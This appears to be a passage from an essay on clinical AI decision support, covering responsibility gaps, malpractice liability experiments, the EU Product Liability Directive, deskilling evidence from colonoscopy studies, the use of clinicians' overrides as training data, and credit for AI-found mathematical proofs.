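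1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The developers of a trained system cannot foresee or control its individual outputs.
3. A doctor who cannot see why the system produced an output cannot tell when it is mistaken.
4. The system itself cannot bear responsibility.
5. Therefore, when a mistaken output harms a patient, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

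The second premise is true of individual outputs, but developers can foresee kinds of mistake. PE-TER's developer cannot predict that the system will misjudge this patient tonight, but it can measure how often the system errs with people who have bled before. Berz points out that English law generally requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. She allows that there may be kinds of error nobody could have known about, especially soon after a system comes into use.

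The third premise is too strong for Dr Parker, who can check PE-TER's inputs and examine the patient. It applies to a doctor who has neither the time nor the means to test the output.

The first premise is plausible for blame but not for liability. Societies often decide in advance who will pay for a harm, whether or not the payer could have prevented it. Before PE-TER goes into use, a hospital and a developer could agree that the developer pays for errors within the approved uses and the hospital pays for errors outside them. They could also name a doctor who must investigate every serious incident and explain it to the family.

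People can also share responsibility. Kempt and Nagel's second physician takes on part of the responsibility for a disputed diagnosis. Berz mentions schemes that divide the payment between several parties, and no-fault funds that compensate patients without finding anyone negligent. She would consider them where opacity makes tracing responsibility systematically impracticable. When responsibility is shared, each party can blame the others, so sharing works best when each has a specific task. With a no-fault fund, the family also receives payment without an explanation of why the patient was harmed.

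These replies leave only a small gap in responsibility. A well-tested system may make an error that nobody could have expected, and a doctor may have good reasons to follow its advice. In that case, nobody is to blame, as with a rare reaction to a well-tested drug, but the patient still has a claim to an explanation and perhaps to compensation.

Missing records may be a more common obstacle. Berz describes an English case, *Keefe*, in which the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had not taken the noise measurements the law required. A hospital could face the same treatment if it had a duty to keep a record of what PE-TER displayed and deleted that record. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, once its postponed duties apply.

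### The moral crumple zone

Pozzi and colleagues list closing responsibility gaps as one benefit of letting clinicians overrule AI systems. A hospital can formally close the gap by making Dr Parker responsible for every decision, but she may then take the blame for things she could not control.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human nearest to an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In this analogy, the human absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

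One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Much of the blame went to the operators. A presidential commission agreed that their actions had made the accident serious, but also faulted their training, the control room's design, the companies involved and the regulator.

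Dr Parker would be in a similar position if her screen wrongly showed that PE-TER had taken the old bleed into account. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the phrase "clinician in the loop" is already shifting responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Some doctors expect to carry that responsibility. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said, "I think, ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor."

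Elish chose well-known accidents, so her cases show how blame can shift but not how often it does. Being responsible for the result does not by itself make a doctor a crumple zone. If Dr Parker had time to examine the patient, knew PE-TER's limits and could freely reject its advice, she had real control, and it is fair to expect her to use it.

### Experiments with mock jurors

Few malpractice cases about medical AI have reached a court, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as large, and the doctor either followed the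 advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people for failing comprehension checks or for other reasons.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case.

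| AI's advice and the doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

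In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for a doctor who gave the unusual dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised the score by only 0.68 points, so participants gave agreement with the AI nearly twice as much weight as agreement with normal practice.

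The American pattern was the same in 2023, but the AI's support added only 0.42 points, about a third as much. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, but this result gives no sign of that. However, the second study worded the question differently, so the two sets of ratings are not strictly comparable.

German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople. They rated a doctor who accepted the unusual dose about as highly as one who accepted the standard dose, and gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice.

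These ratings also reflect hindsight. When a patient is harmed, the advice looks right if the doctor rejected it and wrong if she accepted it. Participants may have rated the doctors who rejected the AI lower partly because they knew the outcome, as real jurors would.

Dr Parker's override most resembles the bottom row, since PE-TER recommended the usual treatment. But she should be in a better position than the doctor in the experiment, because monitoring is an accepted alternative for some patients and a fivefold dose was not.

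#### Radiologists who miss a finding

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. Participants judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI system. In the brain case, the results included the following:

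| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Some increase is reasonable when the AI found the bleed, because its finding is evidence that the bleed was visible on the scan. But jurors also need to know how often the AI raises false alarms. In the earlier example with 10,000 patients, 39% of the system's flags were false, so a radiologist who accepted every flag would often be wrong.

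Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right, and that seeing its error rates corrects this. The drop from 50% to 33% may have another cause. If an AI's all-clears are rarely wrong, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see, which makes it easier to excuse the radiologist for missing it too.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a further experiment that the same group published in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who found no bleed on a brain scan that an AI had correctly flagged. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag. When she had read it before the flag and again afterwards, 74 of 140 (53%) did, close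 to the 56% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved.

The radiologist who read twice had formed an independent opinion first and then looked again, so the experiment can't show which of these persuaded people. Two readings also take more time. A hospital that adopts this reading order for legal protection should check that it doesn't make diagnosis slower or less accurate.

#### The incentive to comply

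Grayson Baird, who co-authored the 2026 experiment, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The resulting worry and unnecessary tests fall on the patient.

The worked example shows how much harm this could do. The system flagged a clot in 1,240 patients for whom the doctor found none. If we assume again that her errors are unrelated to the system's, 176 of these patients have a clot and 1,064 don't. If she rejects every flag, she leaves the 176 untreated, each with a warning on file. If she accepts every flag to protect herself, she gives anticoagulants to the 1,064 who don't need them. At a major bleeding rate of 5%, the upper figure that R V and colleagues found, about 53 of them would have a major bleed. When the threshold for treatment is 25%, none of the 1,240 should get the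 drugs on the available evidence, because their chance of a clot is only 14%, but treating them may still be in her legal interest.

Tobia and colleagues point out that the risk of liability depends on how likely harm is as well as on how jurors would judge the doctor's decision. A doctor who is confident that the AI's advice will hurt the patient may be safer rejecting it, because a patient who does well has nothing to sue for.

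The experiments are only a rough guide to real trials because participants read short written cases without opposing experts. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, but the results could still matter in settlements, where both sides have to guess what a jury would do. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) adds that liability probably also influences the hospitals that introduce these tools and the developers who make them.

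### The superseding-cause defence

A developer or hospital may accept that its system gave bad advice and still deny liability. It can argue that the doctor's failure to override the advice was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal chain between the first mistake and the harm.

Suppose PE-TER wrongly recommends the full dose because its developer never tested it on people who had bled before. Dr Parker follows the recommendation and the patient has a major bleed. A jury values the harm at $1 million and finds the developer 50% at fault, the hospital 20% and Dr Parker 30%. If damages are simply divided by fault, the developer pays $500,000. If the court accepts that Dr Parker's failure to override the recommendation was a superseding cause, the developer pays nothing.

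California's AB 2575 would have barred this defence for anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" the system. State law already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Under the April version of the bill, as described in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, defendants could still have disputed causation and foreseeability, and presented evidence that others were partly at fault. In the example, the developer could have argued that Dr Parker's share should be 60% instead of 30%, but not that her mistake excused its own.

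Ortega, the bill's author, told Capitol Weekly that health workers are in a "double bind" because they get the blame if they follow a system that is wrong and risk retaliation if they override it. She also planned to accept developers' request that courts be allowed to consider any reasonable precautions the developers had taken. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* claims that the bill would have stopped companies from avoiding liability by scapegoating a health worker. This overstates the bill's effect if defendants could still argue that the worker was mostly at fault.

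The defence remains available in California because the governor vetoed the bill, but it may often fail. Courts are generally reluctant to treat a later mistake as a superseding cause if the defendant should have expected it. Experiments have repeatedly found that doctors follow wrong advice, so a developer can hardly claim that such a mistake was unexpected. Under the bill, patients would not have had to argue this in each case.

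### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A patient who sues the manufacturer must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

Opacity could make even this hard to prove, so the Directive gives patients some help. Once a patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company does not. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the one in question is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

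The Directive goes further than AB 2575 on the doctor's role. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. In a European version of the example, if PE-TER was defective, its developer would owe the patient the full €1 million even if Dr Parker was 30% at fault. The developer could then try to recover part of that from her or the hospital under national law.

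But one wrong recommendation does not make PE-TER defective. The test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A system that misses 12% of clots might pass this test if its instructions clearly disclose the miss rate. PE-TER has been in use for more than five years, so the new rules would normally cover it only if someone substantially modified it after their start date, perhaps by retraining it.

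National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was negligent, and the patient usually has to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some of these claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it.

The new rules may therefore add to the pressure to follow the system's recommendations. If Dr Parker follows a defective system, the patient can claim from its developer without proving that anyone was careless. If she overrides a sound recommendation and the patient has a second clot, the system was not defective, so the patient can sue only Dr Parker and her hospital.

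## Skill, privacy and understanding in the professions

A hospital could give its doctors good explanations, protect them when they override PE-TER and settle in advance who is liable for mistakes. This would meet most of its obligations to each doctor as an individual. But after ten years of following PE-TER, the doctors might no longer be able to treat a clot well without it. Much of the harm from that loss of skill would fall on patients elsewhere and on future doctors.

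Nearly every test of a system depends on experts who can do the task unaided. For example, specialists who re-read scans to audit a hospital's software may miss many of its mistakes if they learned to read scans from the same software. Hospitals also need people who can continue the work when a system fails. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, gives the example of a cyber-attack in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*.

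A doctor who doesn't mind losing a skill still can't accept that loss on behalf of everyone who relies on the profession to have it. Employers and developers therefore have an obligation to the profession as a whole to preserve its ability to check their systems.

### Who pays to train experts

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms spend too little on training in general skills, because a rival can hire the worker once she has them. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano explains that firms got round this by giving juniors routine work that paid for their training. A law firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. If AI does the reviews, the firm has to pay for the training some other way.

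Suppose a private clinic spends €300,000 on training a radiologist, whose routine readings earn it €250,000 during the training. Once trained, she is worth €300,000 more than her pay to whoever employs her, but half of all trainees leave. The clinic therefore spends a net €50,000 for an expected gain of €150,000, so it trains her. If software takes over most of the routine readings, so that her work earns only €100,000, the net cost rises to €200,000 and the clinic stops training. Clinics as a group would still gain €100,000 from each new radiologist, but they would have to share the cost for the training to happen.

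Garicano suggests that competitors could form consortiums to do this. He also cites Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. Many governments already pay for much of doctors' specialist training, so the problem is probably worse in law and consulting than in medicine.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) work out when apprenticeships survive. They divide the value of what a trained expert produces with AI by the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. For example, if AI alone produces 100 and an expert with AI produces 300, the ratio is 3, which is above the threshold. If AI alone improves to 150 and an expert with AI improves only to 330, the ratio falls to 2.2, and further advances could end the apprenticeship.

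*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who learn by working beside experts. When the best experts automate routine tasks, they need fewer novices, so some novices work for less skilled experts instead and learn less. Output rises at first, but later growth can slow even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, so a medical board that only counted training posts would miss the loss of learning.

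### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen.

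The centres installed the software in late 2021. After that, they used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

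| Period | Software | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | Not installed | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials have exaggerated the benefit of such software because the doctors in the comparison group had become used to having it.

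There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused the whole fall. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani, another of the experts in the Science Media Centre's collection, points out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors tired or rushed. This objection is weakened by the fact that the total workload may have risen much less. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the study counted only diagnostic examinations, some of which presumably replaced screening appointments.

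But the suspension also let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have differed from earlier ones. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age only roughly, by whether a patient was over or under 60, and they did not know the reason for the examination for 37% of patients.

The fall was also much larger among the five women doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. If the women's initial rate was high partly by luck, some of the drop would have happened anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates.

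Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Doctors who had only stopped concentrating could start again without the retraining that a lost skill requires. The centres had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

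### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors over 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
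| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish one, but they are consistent with a drop from 28% to about 23%. The study would also have missed a decline in finding very small growths. The less experienced doctors kept practising for well over a year between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

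Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. This fits Osmani's idea about habits, since people may concentrate less without the software if they expect to have it back the next day.

A Japanese hospital used adenoma-detection software in half of its examination rooms for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 matched patients and found that detection rates did not decline in the rooms without the software, and that doctors with high detection rates improved in those rooms. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, finds this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

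A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the Japanese study found more than twice as many invasive cancers without the software as with it. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. That would be a serious problem, but a different one from losing skill, because it concerns how doctors perform while using the software. The two groups of patients may also have differed despite the matching, since invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook.

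The Norwegian and Japanese results make a lasting loss of skill within a few months seem unlikely, but a lapse in attention is still plausible. None of the three studies followed doctors who had used such software throughout their careers.

### How trainees are to learn

Trainees face a different risk because they have not yet acquired the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "never-skilling" to mean failing to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have built it. "Mis-skilling" means learning a system's errors as if they were correct.

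The clearest evidence on skill comes from schools. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave a basic GPT-4 mathematics tutor to some of about 1,000 high-school students. The tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48%, but they scored 17% lower than the other students in a later exam without it. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm, and such experiments do not establish a durable loss of skill.

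In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, and about half of them had an assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it did worse on these and gave up more readily. Solving fraction problems is very different from practising medicine, but a junior doctor who can get a diagnosis by asking for one faces a similar temptation to ask instead of working it out.

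AI can also teach well. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reviews a small trial in which 12 radiology trainees learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with diagnostic software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* found that trainees who practised stitching kidney wounds with on-screen guidance still did better than the others when tested without it.

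One difference between these studies is that the stitching trainees still had to make every stitch, while the fraction assistant could do the whole task. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) recommends asking for a first attempt, delaying help and giving partial hints. PE-TER could apply this by having a junior doctor enter a plan before it commented, as critiquing systems do. Because this takes longer than displaying the answer, a busy hospital has a reason to switch it off, so the bodies that accredit training may have to require it.

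Experienced doctors may need to learn too. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, describes a growing gap between new experts, who understand AI but have little experience in their field, and older experts, who know their field but understand AI less well. She recommends designing explanations to teach both groups. An explanation that helps a junior doctor learn may be worth providing even if it does little for the immediate decision.

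### Skills that a profession may give up

Some skills may not be worth keeping. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) use "skill reallocation" to describe how clinicians practise part of a task less when a tool reliably takes it over, and attend to something else. A doctor who puts less effort into spotting growths may put more into exposing the whole bowel to view. They compare this with calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is unavailable or misleading.

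This is right in principle, but the Polish figures do not show that the doctors redirected their effort to anything useful. A hospital that uses this argument to justify the loss of a skill should be able to say what its doctors now do better.

Whether professionals can give up a skill depends on how they would discover mistakes without it. In colonoscopy, a laboratory examines the growths that doctors remove, so it can correct many of the software's false alarms. Nobody examines a growth that both the software and the doctor have missed, so doctors' ability to find growths without the software is still worth keeping. The decision also depends on how long patients can wait. If software for planning next month's clinics fails, staff can do the work more slowly by hand, but an emergency doctor cannot relearn how to treat a clot during an outage.

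Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors practise regularly with the AI switched off, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. Practising on real patients may harm some of them. If the difference between detection rates of 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it is real, doctors will miss adenomas in about 29 more patients per 1,000 examined without it. If one examination in 20 is done without the software, they will miss adenomas in about 1.5 more patients per 1,000 overall. Simulations and old recordings avoid this risk and would be adequate for much of the practice.

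Not every doctor has to keep every skill. A profession could have a smaller group regularly practise without intelligent systems, so that its members can audit those systems and teach. But individual hospitals should not decide this alone, because each could assume that another was maintaining the group.

### Overrides as training data

An expert who works with a system may also be training it. Developers of chatbots pay people to choose the better of two replies and train their models on the choices. Singh and colleagues, who work for a company in this field, propose using clinicians' overrides in the same way. If Dr Parker rejects the full dose and chooses monitoring, the developer has a record of an expert preferring one treatment to another for a particular patient, and can later add the outcome.

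They want to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled at the task in question. In a simplified form, the chance that a clinician prefers her alternative *a* to the recommendation *r* is

$$P(a\succ r)=\sigma\big((\beta_0+\beta_1\kappa)\,[R(a)-R(r)]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*R* is the value of an option and *κ* is the clinician's capability, from 0 to 1. The constants β₀ and β₁ determine how much capability matters. Suppose they are 0.5 and 2, and one option is better than the other by 1, but nobody knows which. An override by a clinician with a capability of 0.9 makes the odds about 10 to 1 that her alternative is better. If her capability is 0.1, the odds are only 2 to 1.

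Capability scores address a real problem. In one of the paper's examples, 35 of 50 primary care doctors decline to start a heart drug because they are unsure how to manage it. A system that counted every override equally would learn to stop recommending a good treatment. With capability scores, it could keep recommending the drug, and the clinic could offer the doctors support.

But *κ* is also a running appraisal of each clinician. The system has to infer why she overrode it, and a doctor who has noticed a flaw in the system may at first look much like one who lacks confidence. Singh and colleagues expect supervisors to see some of this analysis. They hold that the right action includes "both clinical value and economic context", so the value *R* also depends on how the clinic gets paid. A doctor who overrides the system for her patient's sake might not want her judgment to train a system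 that also pursues her employer's financial goals.

### What the experts are owed

A hospital could reply that it has already paid Dr Parker for her work and that future patients will benefit from what the system learns. Doctors have long shared their cases for audit and teaching without a fee. This is a good argument against paying her for each override, and such payments would also encourage needless overrides. But it does not justify using her judgments without telling her, or for purposes she could not have expected.

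A doctor should at least know that her overrides train the system and who receives them. If the hospital gives her a capability score, she should be able to see and challenge it. She can also reasonably claim that a score meant for training the model should not decide her pay or promotion. These protections would benefit developers too, because doctors who fear how their records will be used will accept bad advice or give safe-sounding reasons for rejecting it, and either would spoil the data.

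The profession also has a claim to the knowledge its members supply. When thousands of doctors override a system's advice, their decisions may contain knowledge that no textbook has, such as which patients a standard drug suits poorly. If a company keeps this inside a private model, other doctors cannot check or teach it. Publishing the main patterns, without names, would return some of it to the doctors who supplied it.

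The Right to Override Act (S. 2997), a U.S. Senate bill, would restrict who sees such records. It defines override data as any data about following or departing from a system's outputs, including audit logs, so it covers a doctor who accepts every output as well as one who often objects. An employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing this data about a particular professional, or about a group whose members someone could reasonably identify. Removing names may not be enough, because a clinic with only one nurse practitioner identifies her whenever it reports figures for its nurse practitioners.

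Under the ban's two exceptions, an employer could share the data when telling a patient about a decision in their care, and in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or a breach of the law. Dr Parker's record could therefore be disclosed in the situation she probably fears most, a lawsuit after an override that went badly. This seems fair to the patient, who may have no other way to find out what happened.

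Employers could still review how well the AI performs. But the bill restricts sharing, not collection, and does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a hospital's own managers could look at one doctor's overrides. The bill would probably prevent a hospital from sending Singh and colleagues' company a named capability record for each clinician, but the hospital could calculate the scores itself and send only pooled results. The bill has no exception for research, which could make it harder for outsiders to study automation bias among individual doctors.

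### Proofs that nobody disputes

In mathematics, a system can settle a question and leave experts nothing to dispute. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company's models found the proof on 18 October. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day, and OpenAI published both versions on 26 October. The result also settles two other central conjectures.

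A month earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that using them as a benchmark harms mathematics because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

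This view of mathematics predates AI. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, recalls that the Fields medallist William Thurston wanted to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, likewise describes expanding human understanding as the primary goal.

Two correct proofs of the same rule can differ in how much they help a reader discover related results. For example, the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof shows that if the rule holds for *n*, adding the next odd number gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². A computer can confirm that this proof is correct. Another proof uses dots arranged in a square. Adding an L-shaped strip along two sides makes the next square, and the strip always contains the next odd number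 of dots. A reader who has seen this can try the same idea with cubes and discover that 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64, or 4³.

A checked proof fully justifies a theorem, but mathematicians may still not know which idea makes the proof work or where else that idea applies. They may also not know how the AI system found it. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven, told Scientific American that technology companies often keep such details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

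A company that publishes a proof and moves on to the next famous problem owes the field at least a readable account of the main ideas, a description of its methods, and someone who will answer questions. Mathematicians are free to study a correct proof and can use the theorem immediately, as they could if a person had written an obscure proof, but that person would normally give talks and answer questions about it. The company leaves that work to others while taking much of the publicity. It has this obligation even if the proof harms nobody and no third party, such as Dr Parker's patient, is at risk.

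### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians and AI companies also disagree about authorship. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) reserves credit for humans. Thousands of mathematicians have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

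Readers use credit to learn who made a discovery and whom to ask about it. If a model found the whole proof, naming only people can misrepresent the discovery, and a university might then appoint someone for work they did not do. Naming the model is more accurate, but a model cannot be answerable for the paper. A company can be, but readers still need to know which of its staff understand the proof. It is probably fairest to describe the model's contribution in the paper and list as authors only people who can explain the proof.

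That rule would also help young mathematicians. They have traditionally made their names by solving open problems, much as junior lawyers learned by reviewing contracts. Companies are now solving some of the best open problems. If universities also gave credit for explaining a machine's proof well, a student could build a career on that work and learn the mathematics by doing it.
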